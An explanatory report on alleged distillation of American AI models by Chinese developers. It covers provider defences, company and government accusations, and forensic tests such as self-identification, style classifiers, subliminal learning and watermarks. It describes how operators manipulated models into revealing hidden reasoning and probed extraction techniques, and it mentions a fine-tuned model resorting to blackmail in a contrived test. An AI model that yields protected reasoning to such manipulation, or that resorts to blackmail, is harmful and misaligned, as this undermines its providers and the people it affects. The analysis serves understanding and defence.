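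Companies can help each other detect copying by sharing information. Anthropic found that some accounts in one proxy network carried requests from three Chinese developers, so information about a network could be useful to every provider it reaches. The company says it shares intelligence with other developers and the authorities where appropriate. ASIS International reported that the White House also planned to tell American AI companies about foreign attempts at large-scale distillation and help them coordinate. In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA published a joint advisory on the Chinese campaigns. Such warnings can speed up detection but do little to discourage the copiers, and writers at Lawfare doubted that the White House plan would frighten China's AI laboratories.

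### What a useful answer gives away

It is hard to prevent copying by changing or withholding text without also making the answers less useful to customers. If an altered answer still contains everything the customer needs, another model can usually rewrite it into something a student model can learn from, as Ngo and Chattopadhyay found. The rewritten text doesn't have to match the teacher's reasoning exactly, since RL can improve on a rough copy. If the answer leaves something out, the customer loses it too. Javaheri and colleagues give the example of a proof with missing steps, which is inconvenient for a rival but may be useless to a mathematician. They expect a company that makes its answers worse to lose customers to a competitor with a better model and weaker defences.

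The interests of customers and copiers do differ in some cases. A customer who wants the answer to a calculation may not need the working, so hiding it hinders a copier more than it bothers the customer. But a provider can't hide a coding agent's code or actions from the customer, so hiding the reasoning probably protects a coding agent less than a model that only answers questions. The published experiments on reconstructed reasoning, however, mostly concern mathematics rather than coding.

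A provider can also make its model refuse requests on a narrow range of dangerous subjects. Anthropic's Fable model has strict safeguards on cybersecurity, and the company says that the Chinese developer Zhipu gave up trying to collect Fable's skills in that field because of them. Zhipu's staff then sought those skills from another American company's leading model and used Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade its answers, because they judged the safeguards on both models to be weaker. Fable's safeguards presumably also lead to more refusals for legitimate security researchers.

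Javaheri and colleagues want more work on detection systems that link related requests across accounts and act before the copier has collected much. Such systems could also catch a rival who uses the model to grade another model's work. Spoiling the text is little use against that, because a grade is a single number and an honest customer needs it to be right.

The strictest option is to sell the best models only to vetted customers. Anthropic had seen no attempts to distil Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview, which aren't available to the general public. Vetting may not work as well for a popular product, because a company with millions of customers can't examine each of them closely. An approved customer could also save the model's answers and pass them on.

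## What is the evidence that Chinese developers collected American models' outputs?

There is strong evidence that Chinese developers collected American models' outputs on a large scale. Almost all of it comes from American AI companies and the US government, and outsiders can't inspect the logs behind it. The evidence that the developers trained particular models on those outputs is weaker.

### The accusations

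OpenAI began raising concerns in private soon after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and investigated with Microsoft whether DeepSeek had obtained data without permission, according to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times (2026). On 12 February 2026 OpenAI made more specific accusations in a memo to a committee of the US House of Representatives. Seetharaman and Arámburo, reporting for Reuters, quote its claim that accounts associated with DeepSeek employees had got around OpenAI's access restrictions through third-party services that hid the source of requests. OpenAI also accused DeepSeek employees of writing code to collect outputs for distillation. It linked most of the distillation it had seen to China and some to Russia. Neither report gives a number of exchanges or accounts.

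Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026), published the same day, describes one campaign of more than 100,000 prompts that tried to make Gemini reveal its full reasoning. The range of questions suggested an attempt to copy Gemini's reasoning in languages other than English. Google says it recognised the campaign in real time and protected the reasoning. Google attributed extraction attempts in general to companies and researchers around the world, without naming any company or country.

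Google's report is therefore poor evidence against Chinese developers in particular, though others have cited it against them. Helen Toner, who heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, wrote that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all reported attacks by Chinese AI firms (Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*), but this is true only of OpenAI and Anthropic.

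Anthropic has published the most detail. On 23 February it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. On 10 June it accused Alibaba in a letter to two senators. In September it described campaigns by seven Chinese developers: Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek, Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai), Xiaomi, SenseTime and MiniMax.

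On 22 July, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science and technology adviser, accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most powerful generally available model (Chow 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). In a joint advisory on Chinese distillation campaigns on 8 September, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) said that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai had extracted "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges" from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies also called distillation the core of these companies' AI development, which is a much larger claim than that they collected data.

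The advisory may not be independent of the companies' reports. According to Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic strongly supported the investigation behind it. But the agencies' list differs from Anthropic's, adding StepFun and leaving out Xiaomi and SenseTime.

OpenAI made another accusation on 30 September in *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, which describes an operation to extract hidden reasoning from its models. OpenAI first observed the operation in early July. It linked a core group of the accounts involved to people associated with Moonshot, but Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack*, pointed out that it offered no hard evidence for the link.

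### Anthropic's counts

The most detailed public counts come from Anthropic. The table combines the figures from its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), its June letter and its September report. All exchange counts are minimums.

| Company | Disclosed | Exchanges | Accounts | Period | Main targets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | February | 150,000 | not given | not given | reasoning, grading, politically safe answers |
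| Moonshot | February | 3.4 million | hundreds | not given | tool use, coding, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | February | 13 million | not given | not given | coding, tool use |
| Alibaba | June | 28.8 million | almost 25,000 | 22 April to 5 June | software engineering, long tasks |
| Alibaba | September | 151 million | over 3,500 at the peak | May to July | reasoning traces, software engineering, long tasks |
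| Moonshot | September | 23 million | 5,380 in one ten-day operation | May to July | reasoning traces |
| DeepSeek | September | 12.1 million | not given | 14 days in July | reasoning traces |
| Zhipu | September | 3.4 million | 273 in one ten-day operation | 17 days in June and July | reasoning traces, cybersecurity |
| Xiaomi | September | 400,000 | over 1,500 | 20 days in March and April | coding sessions |
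| SenseTime | September | not given | not given | not given | bought transcripts |
| MiniMax | September | not given | not given | not given | transcripts from its own proxy service |

Adding these figures together would probably count some exchanges twice, because both Alibaba counts cover 1 May to 5 June. The periods also differ in length, and Anthropic doesn't explain how it chose them. If it picked each developer's busiest weeks, the counts would overstate normal traffic. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a report from the American think tank SCSP, warns that nobody has independently verified the February and June figures.

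The totals are also a misleading way to compare companies, because they cover periods of different lengths. Moonshot's September total is nearly twice DeepSeek's, but Moonshot averaged about 250,000 exchanges a day over three months, while DeepSeek averaged about 860,000 a day over two weeks. Alibaba averaged about 1.6 million a day.

The Alibaba counts are hard to reconcile. The June letter gives 28.8 million exchanges over 45 days, or 640,000 a day. Even if all of them took place in May and early June, the September total leaves more than 122 million for the 56 days from 6 June to the end of July, or about 2.2 million a day. Either Alibaba's traffic more than tripled after the letter, or Anthropic later identified earlier traffic that it had missed. Traffic could have grown that much, since Anthropic reports a peak of nearly 3 million exchanges in a day. If Anthropic missed earlier traffic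 instead, that would suggest its other counts are too low as well.

The number of exchanges also doesn't measure how much training data a developer obtained. A coding agent sends a new request after each action, so a single programming task can take dozens of exchanges. Some of the traffic had other purposes. Zhipu sent over 3 million requests in ten days, and Anthropic says most of them were for cleaning up material that Zhipu had already collected. On the other hand, transcripts bought from somebody else don't add to the buyer's count.

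### How the developers got access

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere, so Chinese developers go through proxy services. These services open accounts with false identities and stolen payment cards, or use access keys stolen from real customers. Anthropic found one network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers.

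The NSA, CISA and FBI describe other routes to American models, including cloud companies and services that offer many developers' models through one interface. These services can hide the original customer's identity even when no one is trying to deceive. The agencies also say that Chinese companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers, which lowered the cost.

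Some developers used other people's conversations. According to Anthropic, SenseTime bought transcripts that apps and proxy services had saved of their users' conversations with Claude. MiniMax allegedly set up a proxy service through a shell company with no visible connection to MiniMax. The service sells only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, not MiniMax's own, so Anthropic infers that MiniMax created it to collect transcripts. That is possible, but a company could also run such a service to make money from customers in China who can't buy Claude directly.

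Moonshot and DeepSeek allegedly passed their own customers' requests to Claude in secret, so a customer who thought they were using Moonshot's Kimi model would get an answer written by Claude. Anthropic counted almost 300,000 such requests from Moonshot over ten days and says that Moonshot saved at least some of the exchanges for training. DeepSeek reportedly checked for requests from coding tools such as Claude Code and forwarded some of them.

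This gave the developers coding tasks from real users, which are harder to invent than exam questions. It also sent the customers' private information to an American company. In one case, an engineer at a large Chinese state-owned enterprise revealed internal code and working passwords while using what appeared to be Kimi. In another, DeepSeek forwarded requests that exposed passwords for a Russian government database.

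Xiaomi is accused of answering its customers with its own MiMo models, saving the conversations, and later replaying them through Claude to produce training data. Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi offered MiMo-V2-Pro for free to gather conversations for this purpose, because most of the replaying began just as the free trial was ending. The timing is some evidence for this, but companies often offer free trials to win customers, and Xiaomi may have decided to reuse the data only afterwards.

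Several developers also tried to extract Claude's reasoning, which is hidden from customers. Alibaba's requests each included a fixed instruction that made Claude write out its reasoning in the visible answer. Each reply from Claude also comes with an encrypted reference to its reasoning. Moonshot and DeepSeek used these references in new sessions, where they got Claude to turn them back into text. According to OpenAI, the operators in the July operation similarly manipulated its model into reproducing its protected reasoning, without breaking OpenAI's encryption or getting into its databases.

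### Linking the requests to a company

Proxy services make it hard to tell who sent a request, and Anthropic has explained its attributions only in outline. In February it cited internet addresses, technical data attached to the requests, and the servers the senders used. It also said other companies had in some cases seen the same senders on their platforms. Anthropic traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers and matched data from Moonshot's requests to the public profiles of senior staff.

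The case against MiniMax rested partly on timing. Anthropic found that the traffic matched MiniMax's published product plans. It was still watching the campaign when it released a new Claude model, and nearly half of MiniMax's traffic moved to that model within 24 hours. An ordinary business might also upgrade quickly, so the move alone wouldn't prove distillation, but it does suggest that one organisation controlled many of the accounts.

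The content of requests to Claude is stronger evidence of distillation than the identity of the people who sent them. A Chinese engineer who just wants help with code also has to get around Anthropic's restrictions, so a false account is evidence only of unauthorised access. SCSP similarly points out that not all customers of proxy services are distilling.

According to Anthropic, DeepSeek gave Claude completed answers and asked it to imagine and write out the reasoning behind them. Someone who only needed the answers would have little use for that reasoning, but a developer needs it to train a reasoning model. DeepSeek also asked for politically safe replies to questions about dissidents and Chinese party leaders. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek wanted to use these replies to train its own models to avoid censored subjects.

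A later case is even harder to explain as normal use. A developer that Anthropic doesn't name sent over 12,000 test requests, each with a different technique for extracting Claude's reasoning. Most of the techniques failed, and the developer then used the ones that worked in a larger campaign.

Forwarded customer requests also help show who collected the outputs. If messages that people send to Kimi arrive at Claude, somebody between those people and Kimi must have redirected them, most likely Moonshot. A dishonest reseller of Kimi could have done it, but it would have had little reason to substitute a more expensive model unless it was using stolen keys. Anthropic says it also found the system Moonshot built to extract reasoning from the saved exchanges, which points to Moonshot rather than a reseller, but it hasn't published what it found.

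Shared proxy networks are another problem for the counts. Some accounts that carried Alibaba's requests also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi. Attributing all of an account's traffic to one company would overstate that company's share, and Anthropic doesn't say how it separated the requests. This matters less for whether collection took place, because even if half the exchanges attributed to Alibaba were not its own, more than 75 million would remain.

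### How far outsiders can check

There is reason to be sceptical of these reports, because the companies that wrote them have an interest in the accusations. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and supports restrictions on selling advanced chips to China. It argued in its February post that the campaigns strengthen the case for these restrictions. OpenAI has a commercial interest too, because free Chinese models compete with its paid ones. Both companies have good reasons not to publish the full logs, which contain customers' private data and would reveal how the companies detect copying. But they could let an independent auditor examine a sample, and the published reports don't describe any such audit.

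The companies' accounts support each other to some extent. In February, OpenAI and Anthropic both accused DeepSeek of using intermediaries to hide its identity, and both later linked Moonshot to attempts in July to recover hidden reasoning. This agreement makes a mistake less likely, but the companies also share information about suspicious accounts, so one company's error could spread to the other.

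Toner's testimony is among the more useful outside assessments. She has criticised narrow responses to distillation and thinks Chinese researchers are innovative, but she found "strong evidence" that Chinese companies were extracting capabilities from American models. She relied on public reports from companies, not on logs, and had served on OpenAI's board until 2023. Her testimony predates Anthropic's June and September disclosures, which described much larger campaigns.

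### Dates that don't fit

The joint advisory contains at least one serious error. According to the NSA, CISA and FBI, DeepSeek distilled 12 American models "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train V3, its general-purpose model, and R1, which it made from V3. But DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 on 20 January 2025, and Fortune (2025) discussed both on 29 January. Most of the 12 American models did not exist yet.

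DeepSeek later released updated versions of V3 and R1 under the same names, and these could have used outputs from newer American models. For each American model, the table lists the first version of V3 or R1 released after it.

| American model on the list | Release | Next version of V3 or R1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | V3, December 2024 |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | V3, December 2024 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | V3-0324, March 2025 |
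| Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews | April 2025 | R1-0528, 28 May 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 22 May 2025 | R1-0528, 28 May 2025 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | V3.1, 21 August 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | V3.1, 21 August 2025 |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | V3.1, 21 August 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | V3.2, December 2025 |

The remaining two entries, "GPT-4 Mini" and "GPT-4 Nano", don't match the names of any OpenAI products. They may refer to GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano, which came out in April 2025.

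If "V3" includes everything up to V3.2, DeepSeek could have used all of these models, though in some cases it would have had very little time. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, came out only six days before R1-0528, so any answers from it more likely went into a later version of V3.

But the later versions don't resolve the problem with the collection period. Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 at the end of September, so DeepSeek couldn't have collected their answers by the middle of the year unless it had access before their release, which the agencies don't suggest. The agencies may have merged evidence from several campaigns and given the dates of only the first.

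The agencies also seem to mean the original R1, since the same part of the advisory describes R1 as "released in early 2025". Of the listed models, only GPT-4 and GPT-4o were certainly available in time to help train it, along with GPT-4o mini if that is what "GPT-4 Mini" means. The list doesn't include OpenAI's o1, the reasoning model that Fortune suggested as a possible source for R1. The advisory therefore adds little to the evidence about how DeepSeek first trained R1.

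The entry for MiniMax has a similar mistake. The agencies say MiniMax improved its M2 model by distilling several American models, including Gemini 3 Pro. But MiniMax released M2 in October 2025 and Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November, so the claim could be true only of a later version of M2. The list for Moonshot oddly includes gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model whose answers Moonshot could collect without a false account.

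These errors show that nobody checked the list carefully against release dates, so the advisory is weak evidence about which American model contributed to which Chinese one. They don't show that the agencies invented the campaigns, and the broad claim about DeepSeek agrees with what OpenAI and Anthropic reported.

### Fable 5 and Kimi K3

Kratsios claimed in July that Moonshot trained Kimi K3 on Claude Fable 5, and the joint advisory repeated the claim in September. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes the Moonshot employee Randy Xian, who wrote sarcastically, "We trained a brand new frontier model in JUST 15 DAYS." Xian points out that K3 came out on 15 July, two weeks after Fable 5 became public on 1 July.

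Moonshot may have had longer than that. eWeek's *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* mentions a restriction on Fable 5 that began on 12 June, which implies that at least some customers had access before then. Access may have resumed, rather than started, on 1 July.

Two weeks is too short to pretrain a frontier model, but it can also be long enough to fine-tune one on another model's answers. Muennighoff and colleagues trained their much smaller student on 1,000 traces in 26 minutes. A developer with an almost finished model could train it on some of Fable's answers in the last days before release. So Xian's dates rule out Fable 5 as the main source of K3's abilities, but Moonshot could still have used it.

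However, there is little published evidence for the accusation. Anthropic's September report covers Moonshot's activity from May to July and doesn't connect Fable 5 to K3. It describes the campaigns as targeting Opus models, and nearly all the customer requests that Moonshot forwarded went to Opus. The government may have information that neither it nor Anthropic has published.

### Replies from the companies and from Beijing

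The accused companies have said little about the main disclosures. DeepSeek and its parent company, High-Flyer, did not immediately respond when Seetharaman and Arámburo asked about OpenAI's memo. Alibaba did not immediately respond to questions about Anthropic's June letter, according to Euronext's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times also had no answer from Alibaba when it published an article on 25 June. Xian wrote from a personal account, not for Moonshot. The companies' silence is not an admission, because a company may have legal reasons to keep quiet.

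*Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), a Global Times article, quotes Tian Feng in defense of Alibaba. Tian calls the accusation an attempt to "kick away the ladder" and says that distillation is common throughout the industry. He used to head a research institute at SenseTime, which Anthropic also accused three months later.

In July, China's government accused American AI companies of training on Chinese models, many of which anyone can download. On 9 September, the day after the joint advisory, a spokesperson for China's Ministry of Commerce called the American allegations groundless and without legal basis. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that the spokesperson described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones. The spokesperson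 also said China would take "resolute countermeasures" if the United States used the issue to suppress Chinese companies.

The double standard is a fair complaint about distillation in general. It is less relevant to these accusations, because training on a model that its developer has published is different from using stolen keys to reach one that isn't sold in China. In its reported remarks, the Ministry didn't address the false accounts, the forwarded customer requests, or whether the named companies collected answers from Claude or GPT.

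Some experts outside China also objected, mostly to the word "theft". Shen quotes researchers who called the American claims political and noted that a model's output has no copyright protection. Toner describes the distillation campaigns as a breach of the providers' terms of service, and says they might also count as taking trade secrets if they let a developer recreate a competitor's training data. This dispute is about the law and doesn't bear on whether developers collected the outputs.

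### From collected answers to trained models

Providers can see customers' requests and the answers their models return, but they normally can't see what customers do with those answers. Even so, the accusations name many of the models allegedly developed with them. Anthropic says Alibaba used Claude's reasoning to help train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. The NSA, CISA and FBI say Moonshot used GPT-4o for Kimi K2, and StepFun used data from nine Claude and GPT models to improve its Step 4 model's coding.

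Anthropic may have better evidence for some of these claims than an ordinary provider would, because the developers used Claude as an assistant while they worked. SenseTime had Claude write the software for its distillation project, then launch and monitor the training runs. Anyone who could read those requests would see that training was taking place. Alibaba also used Claude to build internal systems for developing models, so its requests could have revealed what it planned to do with the transcripts. Anthropic doesn't say whether it learned about Qwen this way.

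Even a record of a training run wouldn't necessarily show whether a transcript was used in the final version of a model such as Qwen, because developers collect much more data than they keep and run many experiments whose results never reach a released model. The case against MiniMax depends partly on a match between the timing of its traffic and its release schedule. That match makes training likely but doesn't show what went into the finished model.

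The counts also don't measure how much a model improved. Anthropic says its research found that fewer exchanges could significantly improve a model's coding and reasoning, but its report doesn't include the results of those experiments. If the finding is right, the developers had enough exchanges to improve their models.

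## Can a finished model show which model it learned from?

A finished model can carry traces of another model's text, and outsiders can look for them without seeing anyone's logs. These traces can make it likely that a developer trained on that text, but they rarely show how the developer got it, and they don't measure how much the model learned from it.

### Models that give the wrong name

In January 2026, users noticed that Moonshot's new Kimi K2.5 sometimes called itself Claude, according to Morningstar's *Meet Kimi K3, the newest Chinese AI model haunting Silicon Valley*. *Some models don't identify with their official name*, a survey of 102 models, found that K2.5 gave another model's name 39% of the time and DeepSeek V3 16% of the time.

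Supervised fine-tuning can easily make a model say it is Claude, since a student that trains on answers beginning "I'm Claude" learns to begin that way too. Lambert thinks this is why Chinese models say they are Claude. But a developer could delete those sentences from the training data or replace "Claude" with its own model's name.

Deleting the names may not be enough to hide which model the training data came from. Zhong (2026), in *Model self-identification could be subliminally transferred*, collected several models' answers to 1,000 everyday questions, dropped any that mentioned an AI model or company, and fine-tuned open models on the rest. The table shows the results for one of them, the base model OLMo-3-32B.

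| Answers used for fine-tuning | Says it is GPT | Says it is Claude |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25.6% | 4.0% |
| Written by people | 45.5% | 2.8% |
| GPT-4o's | 70.5% | not given |
| Claude Sonnet 4's | not given | 52.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5's | not given | 54.0% |

Zhong's explanation is that the base model had read a lot of AI-written text in pretraining and learned which name goes with which style, so fine-tuning it to write like Claude also made it call itself Claude. Rewriting the Claude answers in clipped "caveman" English removed nearly all of the effect in two of the three models tested this way. Each result comes from a single training run, so small differences may not mean much.

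A wrong name doesn't prove copying, because web text can give a model the wrong name even if its developer collected nothing from a rival. OLMo-3's pretraining data mentions ChatGPT 62.8 million times. *Who do LLMs self-identify as* tested 190 models with short questions in eight languages, and about 60% gave a wrong name at least once. American models make this mistake too. One Claude model identified itself in Chinese as Alibaba's Qwen, and a Claude reply in Russian gave the name DeepSeek-V3.

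"At least once" is an easy threshold to meet, because each model gave 320 answers. A model that gets its name wrong only 0.5% of the time has an 80% chance of doing so at least once.

A wrong name is more informative when a model gives it consistently. When Kimi K2 and K2.5 gave a wrong name, it was Claude at least 95% of the time, while Perceptron Mk1 gave more than a dozen different wrong names. But OLmo's instruction-tuned versions gave the name ChatGPT just as consistently, so a consistent mistake doesn't prove secret copying either.

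### How an innocent model fails the test

Suppose a Chinese developer pretrains a model on the same public text as OLMo-3-32B, then fine-tunes it only on answers written by people. A tester asks it 22 questions about its identity, eight times each, as Zhong did. If it behaves like OLMo, about 80 of its 176 answers will identify it as GPT.

The tester assumes that a model that wasn't copied from GPT would make this claim 5% of the time, or about nine times. Chance can't explain a result of 80, but the tester is wrong to conclude that the developer copied GPT, because the test didn't rule out public text as the cause.

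A fair test compares the suspect model with a control, the same base model fine-tuned on human answers. In Zhong's experiment, a model trained on GPT-4o's answers identified itself as GPT 70.5% of the time, compared with 45.5% for the control. One such answer is only about 1.5 times as likely from the model trained on GPT-4o's answers as from the control. If the tester initially thought the chance of copying was 50%, one such answer should raise it to about 61%.

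A claim to be Claude would be much stronger evidence. By the same calculation, that claim is about 19 times as likely after training on Sonnet 4's answers, so it would raise the chance that the model was trained on them from 50% to 95%. Repeating the question would add less evidence than the first answer, because all the answers come from the same model.

These figures apply only to OLMo. Outsiders usually can't make the comparison for a commercial model, because they don't have a version trained on everything except the suspected answers. Newer web data also contains more text generated by Claude, so a model that wasn't deliberately trained on Claude's answers may now be more likely to identify itself as Claude.

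### Comparing how models write

In *Quantification of Large Language Model Distillation*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tried to measure copying in two ways. They first used an automated attack that keeps rewriting a prompt until a model misstates its identity. DeepSeek-V3 claimed to be another known model in 25% of attempts and R1 in 29%. When they counted only prompts without identity-related words, the figures fell to 7% and 5%, so leading questions probably produced most of the false claims.

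The attack also worked far better on base models than on their instruction-tuned versions. The base version of Qwen 2.5 with 7 billion weights scored 20.8%, compared with 0.1% after instruction tuning. The likelier explanation is that instruction tuning taught the model its own name. Lee and colleagues concluded instead that base models are more distilled, but that can't be right as stated, because the tuned model is the base model with extra training and has seen all the same text. A low score may therefore mean only that the developer trained the model carefully on questions about its identity.

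Their second measure compared models' answers with those of one version of GPT-4o. An AI judge rated how similar the answers were in style, logic and content on a scale of 1 to 5. The table also shows a simpler measure, the overlap in pairs of adjacent words.

| Model | Similarity to GPT-4o | Word-pair overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 3.63 | 0.213 |
| Doubao Pro (ByteDance) | 3.72 | 0.216 |
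| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.74 | 0.189 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 3.90 | 0.244 |
| Phi-4 (Microsoft) | 4.05 | 0.277 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 4.10 | 0.220 |
| Qwen-Max | 4.17 | 0.252 |
| Another version of GPT-4o | 4.24 | 0.269 |

How similar DeepSeek-V3 appears to GPT-4o depends heavily on the measure. The judge rated it almost as similar to GPT-4o as another version of GPT-4o was. When similarity was measured by word pairs, DeepSeek-V3 scored close to Llama and Doubao, which Lee and colleagues consider less distilled, and well below Phi-4.

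To check the judge's ratings, the researchers fine-tuned a small Qwen model on their evaluation data. Its similarity score on one set of questions rose from 3.55 after one pass to 4.22 after three, so training on a set of answers makes a model's own answers more like them. But similar answers don't prove that one model learned from another, since two models that solve a mathematics problem correctly will often take the same steps.

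Text classifiers avoid some of these problems because researchers can train them on examples from known models. In *Models inherit the writer not who the writer was imitating*, a classifier had to identify whether GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 or Gemini 2.5 Flash had written an answer. It was right 82.1% of the time, compared with a third of the time for guessing. The researchers then had the three models imitate one another and trained student models, including DeepSeek-V3.1, on the imitations.

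On average, the classifier's score for the imitated model rose by about 11 percentage points in the students' own writing, but the students were hardly any more likely to claim to be that model. If Gemini wrote the answers in Claude's style, the student wrote a little more like Claude, but its claims about its identity still tended to follow Gemini. The classifier gave its highest score to the real teacher in 35 of 36 cases. That is encouraging, but there were only three possible teachers and the researchers tested the students straight after fine-tuning, whereas a commercial model has usually had many teachers and a lot of reinforcement learning.

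The short list of candidate teachers is a general weakness of this approach. *Who Taught You That?*, by Wadhwa, Shaib and colleagues, also tries to identify a student's teacher from a fixed set. If the real teacher isn't in the set, a classifier that has to choose from it will pick the wrong one.

Different clues can point to different teachers, as they do for Kimi K3. *Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it* reports that K3 called itself Claude in 4 of 10 replies. The paper also counted replies that introduced an honest answer with phrases like "I want to be direct with you", which is a habit of Claude's. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did this in 88% of replies, K3 in 11% and GPT-5.2 in none. K3 used em dashes in 95% of replies, close to GPT-5.2's 92%, while Sonnet used none. The researchers chose these markers by hand, so they may have missed others that Claude and K3 share.

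They also cite separate tests by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote the start of K3's replies and got it to continue with dated version names such as "claude-opus-4-5-20251101". Claude doesn't use these names for itself, so K3 probably didn't learn them from Claude's ordinary answers. The names appear in saved API records, but also in public code.

### Habits that pass through unrelated text

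A student can also pick up a teacher's preferences from text that doesn't mention them. Cloud, Le and colleagues gave a model a liking for owls and had it write lists of numbers. A student trained on those numbers named owls over 60% of the time, compared with a baseline of about 12%, according to Particle.news' *Nature Study Finds ‘Subliminal Learning’ Lets LLMs Inherit Hidden Traits*.

They call this subliminal learning, and it works mainly when teacher and student start from the same weights. Anthropic describes a theorem that explains why. Suppose the student's weights are θ and the teacher's are θ + d, where d is the small change that made it like owls. The teacher's output on any input then differs from the student's by about Jd, where J is a table showing how much each weight affects each output. One small training step towards the teacher's output changes the student's weights by

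$$\Delta = \eta J^{\top} J d,$$

where η is the size of the step. The product of this change with d shows whether the two point in the same direction:

$$d \cdot \Delta = \eta \lVert Jd \rVert^2 \geq 0.$$

The result can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher, even if the text is only numbers. The argument fails if the two models start from different weights, because their outputs then no longer differ by Jd.

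Subliminal learning is therefore of little use for showing that Kimi learned from Claude, since Moonshot pretrains its own models. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) also reports that it fails when training adjusts all of a model's weights instead of making only a restricted set of changes. But *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites newer work in which preferences did pass between different models, provided the questions covered a wide range of subjects.

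Training on ordinary answers can pass more complex habits between unrelated models. Google DeepMind's *Why do naive SFT filters for safety properties fail* describes training Gemini 3 Flash's base model on 10,000 questions with answers from different teacher models. Answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro made the trained model doubt that the year was 2026 and resort to blackmail in a contrived test. Both habits were much weaker when other teachers answered the same questions.

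The researchers removed the questions most closely connected with each habit, such as those whose answers mentioned a date, but this did little to remove the habit. The habit disappeared when they kept those questions but used another teacher's answers.

In *Open distillation of hereditary traits*, Conmy (2026) found a similar effect across companies. Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B denies about 44% of a set of documented facts on subjects such as Tiananmen and the Uyghurs. Conmy had it answer 20,000 general questions, removed the four that a filter flagged as sensitive about China, and trained Meta's Llama-3.2-3B on the rest. Llama's denial rate rose from about 1% to 35%. Conmy notes that general political content in the answers may explain some of the increase.

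An investigator could therefore look for a teacher's unusual behaviors in a suspected student, but their absence would prove little. Conmy couldn't pass a tendency to blackmail from Google's Gemma to a Qwen base model. Zhong trained another Qwen model until it claimed to be Claude 40% of the time, but it still called Taiwan an inalienable part of China every time it was asked. Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* describes a model distilled from DeepSeek that acknowledged the detention of Uyghurs, which DeepSeek's model had denied.

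### Marks that a provider plants

A provider can make copying easier to prove by watermarking its model's text. In a common kind of watermark, a secret key splits the vocabulary into two halves at each position, and the provider slightly raises the logits of one half. Readers don't notice, but anyone with the key can count the favoured tokens, which should make up about 50% of ordinary text. A model trained on watermarked text may pick up part of the preference for these tokens.

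If g of a student's n tokens come from the favoured half, the distance from 50%, in standard deviations, is

$$z = \frac{g - n/2}{\sqrt{n}/2}.$$

If the student chooses favoured tokens 51% of the time, z is about 0.6 in 1,000 tokens, which could easily be chance. In 100,000 tokens it is about 6.3, which would happen by chance less than once in a billion tests if the tokens were independent. A tester would have to remove repeated phrases to make the tokens close to independent. Even a faint mark can therefore become clear with enough text, and collecting text from an open-weight model is cheap.

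*How to catch a distilled model* proposes a more elaborate scheme. The provider selects neurons that are active between 1% and 50% of the time and assigns each one a secret key, which determines how the provider changes the model's token probabilities. The paper tests this with one Qwen model as the teacher and a smaller one as the student. A student from a rival's model family would be a harder test.

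Both methods require the provider to mark its answers before anyone collects them, so they can't resolve older disputes. Marking also changes the answers slightly. Outsiders need the key to run the test, but publishing it helps copiers remove the mark, so the provider could give it to an independent auditor instead. Even without the key, a copier can paraphrase the answers, which would probably remove much of a watermark based on word choice.

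Invented content, such as the fake tool definitions that Anthropic reportedly added to some Claude Code sessions, may be harder to explain away. If a rival's model tried to use a tool that existed only in those sessions, its developer had almost certainly trained on them, though it could have done so by accident if a customer had published them online.

### Exposure and ability

Kimi's outputs have repeatedly identified it as Claude, which makes it fairly likely that its training data included text generated by Claude. Anthropic's account records strengthen this evidence because they help explain how Moonshot could have obtained the text. Neither the outputs nor the records show how much Kimi improved as a result.

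A small amount of training can leave obvious traces. Zhong's student models started calling themselves Claude after one pass through 1,000 answers to everyday questions, which is far too little training to teach a leading model advanced mathematics or programming. Some teacher models make a student worse, and *Why does off-model SFT degrade capabilities* found that this can happen even when teacher and student are equally capable.

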